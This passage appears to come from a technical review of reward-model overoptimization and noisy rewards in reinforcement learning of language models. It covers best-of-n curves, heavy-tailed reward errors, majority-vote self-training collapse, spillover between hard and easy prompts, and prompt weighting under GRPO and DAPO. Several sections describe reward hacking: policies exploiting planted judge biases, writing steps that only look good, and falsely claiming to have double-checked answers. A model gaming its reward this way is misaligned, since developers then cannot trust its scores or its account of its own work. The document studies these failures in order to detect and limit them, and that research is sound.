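One of their examples is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among ten responses, the small reward model scored "A sponge" highest, and that answer had a gold score of 0.48. Among both 100 and 1,000 responses, it scored an answer about a tornado highest, which had a gold score of −0.34. Single questions do not follow the average curve closely, however. Among 30,000 responses, the highest-scoring answer was a pothole, and its gold score was slightly above the sponge's.

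Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to policies producing responses outside the range on which the reward model was trained. For example, longer answers may be better within the range of lengths in the training data, but no better beyond it. They rule out independent, normally distributed errors as the only cause, because such errors alone never make true quality fall as the reward model's score rises.

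The experiments provide little evidence about reward models near chance. Gao and colleagues trained two such models, each with fewer than 3 million parameters, but left them out because they did not fit the trend. They also found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons remained close to chance and barely improved the policy. So a weak reward model may give little benefit, and the peak in the policy's performance may be hard to see.

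Accuracy also doesn't predict how sharply the curve bends. Wen and colleagues drew best-of-n curves for reward models trained with different shares of flipped labels. Quality hardly fell as optimization increased when the model trained on unflipped labels served as the true reward, but it declined with nearly all the substitutes when the true reward was the model trained with 15% of labels flipped. Some pairs of reward models in the two comparisons agreed about equally often, and under the normal model, pairs with equal accuracy would have the same curve.

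*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in performance for DPO and similar methods, which don't train a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for response length did not remove the decline and may have worsened it, so length was not the only cause.

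### Rare but very large errors

Optimization can also fail when scoring errors are independent of quality but occasionally enormous. Suppose a scorer measures quality perfectly, except that one response in 1,000 gets a huge score by accident. Its pairwise accuracy is 99.9%. Best-of-16 rarely includes such a response and raises quality by 1.74 standard deviations on average. Best-of-1,000 includes at least one 63% of the time, and the average gain drops to 1.19. Best-of-5,000 almost always includes one, and the average gain is only 0.02. If the errors were normally distributed instead, a scorer that ranks only 55% of pairs correctly would gain 0.58 from the same 5,000 responses.

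*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty may fail to prevent this. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once people optimize for it. If scores are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

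The policy can raise its average score while staying close to the starting policy by behaving normally almost all the time and very rarely giving a response with an extreme score. If it gives such responses with frequency f, and the starting policy gave them with frequency f₀, the divergence is roughly f log(f/f₀). Suppose the starting policy exceeds a score of t with probability 1/t². To raise its average score by at least 10, the policy could exceed 1,000 once in every 100 responses, which requires a divergence of 0.082. Exceeding 100,000 once in every 10,000 responses reduces the required divergence to 0.0013, and rarer, more extreme responses reduce it further. If the starting policy's scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require a divergence of at least 50.

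When errors cause the extreme scores, the policy's true quality stays about where it started. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are instead independent and *light-tailed*, as normally distributed errors are, weakening the KL penalty raises quality without limit, provided that quality has no upper limit.

The theorem shows that a bad policy exists, but training may not find it. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both grow under an ordinary KL penalty. They worry more about a fixed cap on the divergence, because a policy at the cap can still raise its score by making its rare responses more extreme.

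Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. Scores for 16,000 responses written by a Llama chat model were approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed. Starling's scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. A search for strings that Starling would score too highly raised its score from 0.33 to only 2.24, and the chat model would almost never write the resulting string. Using that string in 1% of responses would produce a divergence of about 13 from the chat model and raise the average score by about 0.02. These are small models from before 2024, so the result may not apply to current ones. Light-tailed scores also don't prove that a reward model's errors are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably aren't independent.

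Many training setups rule out this mechanism. A verifier that outputs only 0 or 1 cannot produce an extreme score. GRPO also limits the effect of any single score, because the advantage in a group of eight cannot exceed √7, or about 2.65.

A policy can still exploit a bounded reward if it already produces the exploit occasionally. Suppose 1% of a policy's responses use a trick that always earns a reward of 1, while its other responses earn 0.5 on average. Using the trick every time would produce a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6, from the original policy. With a penalty coefficient of 0.01, the penalty would be only 0.046, while the average reward would rise by about 0.5. Training against the verifier that rewarded "python" destroyed a policy's ability to do arithmetic, even though the reward never exceeded 1.

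### How accuracy falls during training

A scorer can become less accurate because training changes the responses it scores. In the earlier example with five equally common answers, the scorer ranks one plausible mistake above the right answer and three other mistakes below it, so it orders 75% of right–wrong pairs correctly. If training later produces 40% right answers, 50% plausible mistakes and 10% other mistakes, the scorer orders only 17% of these pairs correctly, even though the solve rate has doubled from 20% to 40%.

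A scorer's accuracy can fall even when the policy isn't exploiting it. Selection leaves responses with similar scores, which are harder to rank correctly. If the scorer's errors are normally distributed and it ranks 75% of ordinary pairs correctly, it ranks only about 66% of pairs of best-of-16 winners correctly, even though selection has improved their quality. A scorer that starts at 55% would drop to about 53%. Accuracy below 50% is a clearer warning of exploitation, because these errors alone can't cause it.

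Gupta and Joshi describe a 2026 experiment that measured such a change during training, in which an AI judge checked medical answers against a list of criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65% as training went on. There was no such trend with a strong judge. In another experiment, researchers planted eight biases in judges. Policies began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. So how long a weak reward remains useful can vary widely, even between similar errors.

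### Majority votes as rewards

Accuracy can change especially quickly when the policy supplies its own reward. In *TTRL*, Zuo and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 responses to each question, used the most common answer as the label instead of an answer key, and rewarded responses that matched it. They trained on the same benchmark questions they used for testing.

Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, or about eight more of the 30 questions. The vote may not explain the whole gain, since random rewards had raised the same model's AIME 2024 score by 10.2 points in an experiment by Shao and colleagues.

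At the start of training, only 37% of the voted labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. When the vote on a question is wrong, responses that match it are wrongly rewarded and right answers wrongly earn zero. All other wrong answers correctly earn zero. About 13% of the rewards on questions with wrong labels must therefore have been mistaken. Reward accuracy was high because the wrong answers were scattered, so few of them matched the vote. The rewards still did not favour right answers on those questions, and J was negative there, as it is with any wrong answer key.

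Training then makes the voted answer more common. Suppose it has a share p of the responses, and write β for the KL penalty's coefficient. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that training to the optimum for one fixed vote would change its share to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With β = 1, repeated rounds would raise an answer's probability from 30% to 54%, 76% and then 90%. Real training moves only part of the way in each update. But if the most common answer stays the same and every update makes it more common, the policy ends up giving it every time. The final solve rate on that question is 100% if the first vote was right and 0% if it was wrong.

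If every response came to match its question's first vote, every response would earn a reward of 1, and the reward's accuracy would fall to the share of first votes that were right. In the *TTRL* example, it would fall from 92% to 37%. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle, in which a popular wrong answer earns rewards and gains votes in each round. Gupta and Joshi report that this study found the majority was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 questions and 73% of AIME 2024 questions, so the danger is greater on hard prompts.

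Collecting more votes helps when the majority is wrong because the sample is too small, but it makes a wrong majority more likely when the policy's most common answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes these two cases. For example, if a policy gives the right answer 40% of the time and one wrong answer 60% of the time, the majority is right in 27% of cases with nine votes but in only about 5% with 65. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that the majority may reflect a systematic mistake on complex tasks.

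He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using majority votes as labels. Early in training, the policy matched or exceeded one trained with correct labels, but then its test accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report that in one such run, reward accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. He et al. also varied the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts, and tested four other rewards based on the model's own confidence. Nearly every run eventually got worse, and even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps.

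The collapse can go further than the formula predicts. When He and colleagues trained other models, reward accuracy fell nearly to zero by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and by step 40 for Llama-3.1-8B. If the policies had converged on the initial majority answer to each question, the questions where that answer was correct would have kept reward accuracy well above zero. The policies must have lost correct majorities too, probably because a harmful behavior spread across questions.

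The effect of the number of training problems fits this explanation. Qwen3-1.7B-Base remained stable for 600 steps when trained on 32 or 128 problems, but collapsed with 512 or more. He and colleagues repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds. The policy trained on 32 problems reached a KL divergence of 0.057, about half that of the policy trained on 512. He and colleagues suggest that a small set teaches the policy isolated answers and leaves its general behaviour mostly unchanged. Training on the 40 questions of AMC 2023 was also stable and improved accuracy on both those questions and AIME 2024. Zuo and colleagues' success on small benchmarks is therefore compatible with the failures on 17,000 problems.

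### When to stop early

Stopping early is the right response when quality rises before it falls and the developer can see the peak. Plesner and colleagues could have avoided the late decline in the run with their 4-billion-parameter judge by keeping the policy from step 39. Quality also rose and then fell in the majority-vote runs by He and colleagues.

When errors are random and J is positive, stopping early only gives up improvement, although the remaining gains may not be worth the extra computation. If J is negative from the start on the prompts that matter, there may be no good point at which to stop, and the developer should not train on that reward. If the errors only lead to a plateau, stopping there saves computation but doesn't produce a better policy than continuing would.

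The training score usually rises in all of these cases, so it can't distinguish them. The developer needs a separate set of prompts with trusted answers, and the set must be large if the prompts are hard. If a policy solves 5% of 200 such prompts at one attempt each, the standard error is about 1.5 points, so a fall from 5% to 3% could easily be chance. Testing many saved versions and keeping the best also exaggerates the best score, so the chosen version needs a fresh test.

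The developer should track true quality and treat reward accuracy as a secondary sign. In another experiment, He and colleagues had Qwen3 models check their own solutions to Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression with a given value. Reward accuracy dropped at around step 200, apparently because the policy was exploiting its own checks, but later recovered and settled above 0.5. The true reward rose throughout, so a developer who stopped training when reward accuracy dropped would have missed further gains.

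A KL penalty partly substitutes for choosing when to stop training. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score depended only on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, not on the strength of the penalty, so the penalty worked like early stopping. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. When policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters were trained against the same reward model, their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence. If this holds more generally, a developer could find the peak with a small policy and use it as a limit for a larger one, but a comparison of two sizes is weak evidence that it does.

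Collecting new labels on the policy's current responses could allow longer training. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the reward model at k evenly spaced stages would add βd log k to the final gold score. They did not test this calculation, which assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first. Retraining would reduce the harm caused when the policy's responses move away from the reward model's training data, but not the loss from ordinary noise.

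A single stopping point may also suit some prompts and harm others. A majority-vote reward can keep helping on problems where the policy's most common answer is right, even after it has begun to eliminate right answers on other problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a majority-vote study of three models in which average accuracy stayed flat or rose, although the models lost 21.6% of problems and newly learned only 0.7%. To notice such losses in time, the developer would have to track the hard prompts separately and sample several answers to each.

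## Do the effects of training spread between hard and easy prompts?

A policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so rewards for hard prompts can change its answers to easy ones, and vice versa. How far these effects spread largely determines what a developer should do with hard prompts whose rewards are close to chance. If a bad reward affects only the prompt that received it, keeping these prompts wastes computation but does little other harm. If the damage spreads, keeping them can make the policy lose abilities it already had. Dropping them also has a drawback, but a small one if easy prompts teach the policy most of what it needs for hard ones.

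### How an update on one prompt affects another

Suppose an update reinforces response y to prompt x with advantage A. For a small step size η, it changes the log-probability of response y′ to another prompt x′ by about

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \approx \eta\,A\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\cdot\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')$$

The dot product compares the weight changes that would make each response more likely. It is large when the two responses share a method or a format, and close to zero when they have little in common. This is why a general habit, such as skipping intermediate steps, can spread to more prompts than the answer to a single question can.

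Even a little spread from easy prompts could outweigh a near-chance reward on a hard one. The hard prompt from earlier has a 5% solve rate and a verifier with J = 0.10, so under the equation for random errors, the expected push towards right answers is p(1 − p)J/σ = 0.0095. For an easy prompt that the policy solves half the time, scored by a perfect verifier, the push is 0.5, or about 52 times as strong. If just 2% of that push carried over to the hard prompt, it would help about as much as the hard prompt's own reward.

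Systematic reward errors on hard prompts can also reduce accuracy on easy ones. Suppose the policy claims to have double-checked its answer in 10% of its responses, whatever the prompt. On hard prompts, an AI judge accepts every response with this claim and 45% of the others. On easy prompts, a perfect checker gives the reward, and 40% of responses with the claim are right, compared with 50% of the others. The advantage gap in favour of the claim is then +1.1 on hard prompts and −0.2 on easy ones. If the policy always makes the claim equally often on both, the claim will start to become more common whenever hard prompts make up more than about 15% of the training data. Once every response includes it, accuracy on easy prompts will have fallen from 49% to 40%. A policy that could tell the two groups of prompts apart might instead learn to make the claim only on hard ones.

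### Damage to other abilities

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct performed much worse outside mathematics after GRPO training on mathematics problems. The model took four general multiple-choice tests. MMLU covers 57 academic and professional subjects, ARC-Challenge has grade-school science questions, HellaSwag involves choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, and GPQA is the set of difficult science questions described earlier.

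| Test | Before training | After training with correct rewards | After training with noisy rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 60.7% | 61.1% | 50.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 73.9% | 73.9% | 43.9% |
| HellaSwag | 55.0% | 55.9% | 33.9% |
| GPQA | 28.4% | 29.1% | 19.4% |

Training on mathematics with correct rewards did no harm, so the noise must have caused the losses, unless the noisy run failed for an unrelated reason. Cai and colleagues don't give the noise rates for this comparison. By default, their artificial noise randomly accepted 10% of wrong answers and rejected 20% of right ones, which gives J = 0.7. If they used those rates here, the verifier was much better than chance. They also applied the noise to training prompts of every difficulty, so the result is evidence that harm can spread from mathematics to other subjects, but not that it can spread from hard prompts to easy ones.

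The loss is surprisingly large, given that El Mansouri and colleagues used the same error rates with a Llama-3.2-3B model and it lost only 1.8 points on MATH. Cai and colleagues report one score per test without error ranges, so the noisy run may have been unlucky. Formatting errors may also explain some of the loss. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. A score of 19.4% suggests that the model sometimes failed to give a readable answer, although chance could account for part of the gap.

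Other experiments in the same study make it more plausible that training did some real damage. Training with a language model as the direct judge of answers lowered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 12.6% to 8.7%, while training with a rule-based checker raised it to 15.9%. The three Qwen-based models improved with the same judge, but less than with the rule-based checker.

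In another test, Cai and colleagues made the errors depend on the format of the answer. The verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers. It rejected 5% of right answers in ordinary formats and 45% in unusual ones, such as decimals. A given response always received the same verdict. J was at least 0.35 for every format, yet Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy on problems outside the training set fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6% after. None of this noise was specific to hard prompts.

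Comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning provides another kind of evidence. Best-of-n leaves the policy's weights unchanged, so errors on one group of prompts cannot affect results on another. If a reward model's accuracy in a subject predicts the results in that subject under best-of-n but not after training, spillover between subjects is one possible reason. In their study of ten reward models, Wen and colleagues made this comparison for five categories of prompt. The table shows the Spearman correlation between accuracy in each category and the policies' results in mathematics.

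| Category in which accuracy was measured | Mathematics results with best-of-n | Mathematics results with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Hard chat | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Code | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Mathematics | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| Safety | 0.28 | 0.31 |

The reward model's accuracy in mathematics was by far the best predictor of mathematics results with best-of-n, but the worst with PPO. Wen and colleagues suggest that different types of prompts may influence each other during PPO training.

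The table gives only weak support to that suggestion. If rewards in other categories had strongly affected the policy's mathematics, accuracy in those categories should have become a better guide to results in mathematics under PPO. Only the correlation with safety rose, and only by 0.03. A simpler explanation is that PPO results in mathematics varied a lot for reasons unrelated to any of these accuracies. The pattern also doesn't hold for code or safety, where accuracy in the category itself was still the best guide to results under PPO (0.53 in both cases).

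### Supervised training on easy problems

Some of the best-known evidence that benefits spread comes from supervised learning, in which a model learns from example answers instead of from rewards for its own. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, asked how much of the benefit of hard examples a model could get from easy ones. They used Llama-2-70B for their main results and tested it only on hard questions. Their measure compares accuracy after learning from easy examples, after learning from hard examples, and with no examples at all:

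$$\text{Supervision gap recovered} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

The questions came from four datasets and ranged from third-grade science to college-level science and mathematics. The researchers defined difficulty in several ways, including school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. They tried placing eight or ten examples in the prompt, training a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, and fine-tuning a small set of added weights. The last two methods used 160 training examples.

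Easy examples usually recovered 70 to 100% of the gap, but the share shrank when they were much easier than the test. On college-level questions, eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade ones 57%. A high share does not mean that the model learned much, because the gap itself may have been small. Hase and colleagues think the easy examples mainly drew out knowledge that the model already had. They also could not rule out that the model had seen the test questions in its original training data.

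They then added wrong labels, at twice the rate for hard examples as for easy ones. They considered this ratio realistic because experts answer about 90% of MMLU questions correctly but at most 72% of GPQA questions. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, the classifier trained on activations did better on college questions when it learned from easy examples than from hard ones. This result favours cleaner easy data over noisier hard data, but the model did not learn from rewards.

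### Reinforcement learning on easy problems

In reinforcement learning, easy problems can help with hard ones in two ways. The policy may carry over what it learns to hard problems, or a reward model trained on easy problems may still judge answers to hard ones well enough to be useful. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested both in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, using MATH, whose problems have five difficulty levels. They treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard, and used solutions and answers only for the easy problems.

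They trained process (step-by-step) reward models on the easy problems. They also fine-tuned Llemma-7B, a mathematics model, on solutions to easy problems from two sources to get two starting policies. They then trained these policies in several ways, with rewards that could use the answer key on easy prompts but came only from the process reward model on hard ones. DPO here means an iterated version of the method described earlier.

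| Starting policy and training | Accuracy on easy problems | Accuracy on hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| First policy, before reinforcement learning | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| PPO on easy prompts, answer key only | 42.0% | 14.1% |
| PPO on all prompts, with the reward model | 45.4% | 14.9% |
| Second policy, before reinforcement learning | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| PPO on easy prompts, answer key only | 50.8% | 15.3% |
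| PPO on all prompts, with the reward model | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| DPO on easy prompts, with the reward model | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| DPO on all prompts, with the reward model | 49.6% | 10.7% |

The runs on easy prompts with only the answer key are the best test of whether the policy carries over what it learns to hard prompts, because they involved no hard prompts or learned reward. Accuracy rose by 13.8 and 6.7 points on easy problems, and by 1.9 and 0.4 points on hard ones. In log-odds, the scale used in the earlier calculation, the hard problems gained 27% as much as the easy ones in the first case and 11% as much in the second. Both figures are well above the 2% that would match a near-chance reward. But the published percentages imply that the test had 262 hard problems, so the gains amount to five more correct answers in the first case and one in the second, and the true share could be zero.

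When Sun and colleagues added both hard prompts and the reward model to PPO, the policies solved two more hard problems in each case. The improvement was larger on easy problems, where they solved seven or eight more. Because both changes were made at once, it's unclear from these runs which one helped.

The two DPO runs come closest to isolating the effect of hard prompts with unreliable rewards, since they differ only in whether training included those prompts. The run that included them scored 5.3 points lower on hard problems and 4.2 points lower on easy ones, a difference of ten easy problems. We would expect this pattern if the errors a policy learns from hard prompts also affect its answers to easy ones. The evidence is weak, because each setting has only one score and differences of this size could arise by chance. PPO on all prompts showed no such loss, so the effect may also depend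 on the algorithm.

Sun and colleagues kept the saved version of each policy that was most accurate on 500 other problems from all five levels. Selecting versions this way requires an answer key for hard problems, which a developer with a near-chance scorer may not have. It could also have hidden a late decline in the runs that used the reward model on hard prompts.

The evidence that reward models carry over from easy to hard problems is stronger when they only select answers. Sun and colleagues trained a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama and a reward model on introductory programming problems. Using the reward model to choose the best of 16 programs raised the share of interview-level problems solved from 3.3% to 10.7%, and of competition problems from 0% to 3%. A Code Llama trained on all levels solved 5% of the interview-level problems and 2% of the competition problems with a single program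 per problem. The reward model could therefore distinguish right programs from wrong ones on problems harder than those it was trained on. Sun and colleagues judged their reward models mainly by results like these rather than by accuracy, so we can't tell from these experiments how close to chance the scores were.

These experiments are old, and their hard problems are no longer hard for much smaller models. A reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.1% on the same 500-problem test before Cai and colleagues trained it further. But two 2026 results described earlier also suggest that training on some prompts improves performance on others. Rahman and colleagues' Qwen model gained almost as much from eight problems as from 2,048, and He, Zuo and colleagues' training on AMC questions also raised AIME scores. Both results fit the view that a small amount of training brings out abilities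 the model already has, but neither shows that training on easy prompts can replace accurate rewards on problems the policy hardly ever solves.

### Flawed solutions to hard problems

He, Yin and Peng (2024), in *Guiding Through Complexity*, argue for training on hard problems even when most of the example solutions are wrong. (This He is not the author of the majority-vote study.) They started with about 42,000 hard mathematics problems and had GPT-4o-mini split each into two or three easier subtasks. The subtasks' solutions came from the full solution, so they covered no additional mathematics. They replaced between 0 and 100% of the correct solutions in each set with wrong ones and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the result.

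The model trained on hard problems did better than the one trained on subtasks on all five tests, which ranged from college entrance exams to competition and college-level problems. Even when 90% of the solutions to its hard problems were wrong, it beat the model trained on subtasks with 10% wrong by about 11 points on MATH and 16.9 on a set of Chinese college entrance questions. Across all error rates, MATH scores varied by 4.6 points with training on hard problems and 9.4 with training on subtasks.

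A solution with a wrong final answer can still consist mostly of good reasoning. To measure this, He and colleagues read 60 wrong solutions from each of several models and counted the bad steps, meaning those that were illogical or irrelevant. They did not count a step as bad if its only fault was using a wrong number from an earlier step. Bad steps made up 11.7% of the steps in GPT-4o-mini's wrong solutions and 62.6% of those in wrong solutions from an early version of Cohere's Command-R model.

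The share of bad steps mattered more than the share of wrong answers. Training on solutions from a later version of Command-R, with 40% bad steps, gave 32.8% accuracy on MATH. Training on GPT-4o-mini's solutions gave 44.8%, though about 90% of the final answers were wrong in both cases. Training on the early Command-R's solutions was worse than training on subtasks in four of the five tests. So even in this study, hard problems were generally the better choice only when the wrong solutions had relatively few bad steps.

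Solution length may also explain part of the advantage. In a small sample, solutions to the hard problems averaged 13 steps, and those to the subtasks averaged about six. The tests required long solutions, which a model trained on short ones had less chance to practise.

He and colleagues also tried mixing the two kinds of data. Adding subtasks with 10% wrong solutions to hard problems with 50% wrong solutions raised accuracy on MATH from 47.8% to 48.6%, and the average over the five tests from 35.4% to 36.0%. These gains are small, and two quite different mixes have identical published scores on all five tests, which looks like a copying error, so small differences between mixes deserve little weight.

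The results seem to contradict those of Hase and colleagues, who found easy data better when only 20% of the hard labels were wrong. But the two studies gave their models very different amounts of information per example. Hase and colleagues used labels that marked one option in a multiple-choice question as correct, so a wrong label taught the classifier nothing useful. In the experiment by He and colleagues, each example was a full solution written by a stronger model, and Llama could learn from its good steps even if the final answer was wrong.

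### Why these results may not apply to reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every example solution. Its update is

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

which has no advantage term. Good reasoning in a solution becomes more likely even if the solution ends with the wrong answer. In GRPO, the policy writes the solutions itself, so their text contains no methods from a better model. All the new information comes from the rewards. With random errors and J = 0, the average update is zero, however good the reasoning is.

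Training on a data set with 90% wrong solutions is not comparable to training with a reward that is wrong 90% of the time, or even one that is close to chance. Llama-3-8B learned more from GPT-4o-mini solutions that were all wrong than from Llama-3-70B solutions that were 82% wrong. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, Zhu and Kang's all-wrong labels worked no better than a reward for answer format alone.

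A process reward model could in principle give reinforcement learning some of the benefit of partly correct solutions, because it can reward good steps in a solution that reaches a wrong answer. But the reward model has to identify good steps on problems that may be too hard for it, and Tiwari and colleagues showed how easily a policy can learn to write steps that only look good.

Accurate rewards on hard prompts, by contrast, can produce large gains, such as the 79.5-point gain of Mao and colleagues' weakest OLMo-2 model. Easy prompts cannot supply such gains indefinitely. Once a policy solves a prompt 98% of the time, about 85% of groups of eight sampled answers are entirely correct, and with a perfect checker those groups produce no update. As more easy prompts reach that point, further improvement depends increasingly on prompts the policy still fails, where the scorer is also least reliable.

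## Dropping or down-weighting prompts with unreliable rewards

A developer can leave prompts with unreliable rewards out of training or give them less weight. Either choice makes each update less noisy, but it also reduces what the policy can learn from hard prompts.

### Weighting prompts by reliability

Call the expected push towards right answers the signal, and suppose that every prompt in a batch would supply a signal of 1 with a perfect verifier. If errors are random, prompt i then supplies a signal of Jᵢ. Suppose also that each prompt adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the developer multiplies each prompt's update by a weight wᵢ, the batch's ratio of signal to noise is

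$$\frac{\sum_i w_i J_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_i J_i^2}$$

The limit on the right follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The ratio reaches it when each prompt's weight is proportional to its J.

Take a batch of 80 prompts with J = 0.9 and 20 hard prompts with J = 0.05.

| Weights | Signal | Noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all 100 prompts | 73.0 | 10.0 | 7.30 |
| Zero for the 20 hard prompts | 72.0 | 8.94 | 8.05 |
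| Proportional to J | 64.9 | 8.05 | 8.05 |

Dropping the hard prompts loses about 1.4% of the signal but raises the signal-to-noise ratio by about 10%. Using exact weights instead is hardly any better. The accumulated signal grows in proportion to the number of updates, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number, so the smaller batch reaches any given ratio in about 18% fewer updates. Each update also needs 20% fewer rollouts.

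If the developer can only keep or drop a prompt, keeping it raises the ratio when its J is more than about half the average J of the others. If the other prompts have J = 0.9, the threshold is 0.45, or 72.5% pairwise accuracy. Malik and colleagues' nine sound reward models were well below that, with J between 0.15 and 0.23. Under the proportional rule, prompts with J in that range would still get between a sixth and a quarter of the weight of the easy ones.

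### What the calculation leaves out

The ratio treats signal from all prompts as interchangeable. Suppose the 20 hard prompts teach a method that the other 80 never need. Dropping the hard prompts loses 1.4% of the total signal but all of the signal for that method. If they are kept and only their own noise affects the method, its accumulated signal equals one standard deviation of the accumulated noise after 20 updates and five after 500. If the reward errors are random, a developer who can run enough updates would therefore do better to keep the hard prompts. How much the policy could learn from easy prompts instead depends on how well skills transfer to hard ones, and there is little evidence on this.

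A negative J changes the decision. If the hard prompts had J = −0.2, their signal would be −4. Dropping them would raise the ratio by 18% and stop the policy from unlearning any right answers it had. The average J over all 100 prompts would still be 0.68, so a developer who looked only at the average would miss the problem.

Dropping a prompt whose measured J is negative is safer than reversing its rewards. In principle, a prompt with negative J should get a negative weight, which would reward the answers that the verifier rejects, but this requires a reliable estimate of J. An estimate based on 25 right and 25 wrong answers has a standard error of about 0.14 when the verifier is near chance, so a measured −0.2 could easily come from a true value near zero.

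Few developers could label 50 answers to every prompt. They can instead estimate J for a whole subject or difficulty level, or use a stand-in for reliability that needs few or no labels. Most published methods use a stand-in.

### The weights GRPO already applies

GRPO's division by the standard deviation is itself a form of weighting. With a perfect checker and a solve rate of s, right and wrong answers get advantages of

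$$A_{\text{right}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-s}{s}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{s}{1-s}}$$

At a 5% solve rate, GRPO's normalized advantage is +4.36 for a correct response and −0.23 for an incorrect one. At 95%, the values are +0.23 and −4.36. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), GRPO mainly reinforces successes on prompts the policy usually fails and mainly penalizes failures on prompts it usually solves.

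Dividing by σ multiplies a prompt's update by 1/σ compared with subtracting the mean alone. With an accurate checker, this factor is 4.6 for the prompt with a 5% solve rate and 2.0 for one with a 50% solve rate, so the hard prompt gets extra weight. With the near-chance verifier from the earlier examples (J = 0.10), the hard prompt's factor is only 2.0. The factor is lower because that verifier is lenient, not because it is unreliable. A strict verifier that accepts 15% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones also has J = 0.10, but its factor is 4.4, even though about 86% of the answers it accepts are wrong.

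The division also gives the advantages in every group with mixed rewards a standard deviation of 1, so a group scored almost at random changes the weights about as strongly as one scored correctly. This is why the example assumed equal noise.

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) finds a related problem when outcomes are random, such as when a model forecasts the chance of an event and the trainer scores the forecast against what happened. If GRPO only subtracts the mean, the expected advantage stays proportional to the true one. Dividing by the standard deviation as well adds a bias that depends on the policy, and the paper attributes models' overconfidence on such tasks to GRPO. *MAPO* (2025) uses the usual advantage when a group's results are mixed and shifts towards one based on the group's mean as the results become more uniform. Neither method accounts for whether the rewards are correct.

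### Filtering prompts by solve rate

The best-known prompt filter is dynamic sampling, used in *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. It discards a prompt's group of responses if they all receive the same reward. The trainer samples 16 responses per prompt and keeps drawing new prompts until it has a full batch of groups with mixed rewards. The main experiment used batches of 512 groups.

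Adding the filter raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on AIME 2024 from 42 to 50. It was the last of several improvements that together raised the score from 30, so the eight points measure what it adds to the others. The amount of extra sampling depends on how hard the prompts are. At a 5% solve rate, 56% of groups of 16 contain a right answer, but at 1% only 15% do, so the trainer has to sample nearly seven groups on average to keep one. According to *DAPO*, this need not slow training much, because a few very long responses usually take up most of the generation time.

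*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports the opposite result. Accuracy peaked at around step 75, and after that, runs with dynamic sampling improved less than runs without it. They also used more compute. The paper suggests that the filter can remove a prompt's correct responses and leave the bad ones. This explanation doesn't fit the published algorithm, which keeps or discards each prompt's responses as a group, so the cause remains unclear.

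Dynamic sampling, which drops groups whose rewards are all the same, does not protect the policy from near-chance verifiers. Suppose 80 of 100 prompts have a 95% solve rate and a perfect verifier, and the other 20 have a 5% solve rate and the verifier with J = 0.10. With eight responses per group, 34% of the easy groups have mixed rewards, compared with 99% of the hard ones. The hard prompts make up 20% of the data but 42% of the groups that pass the filter.

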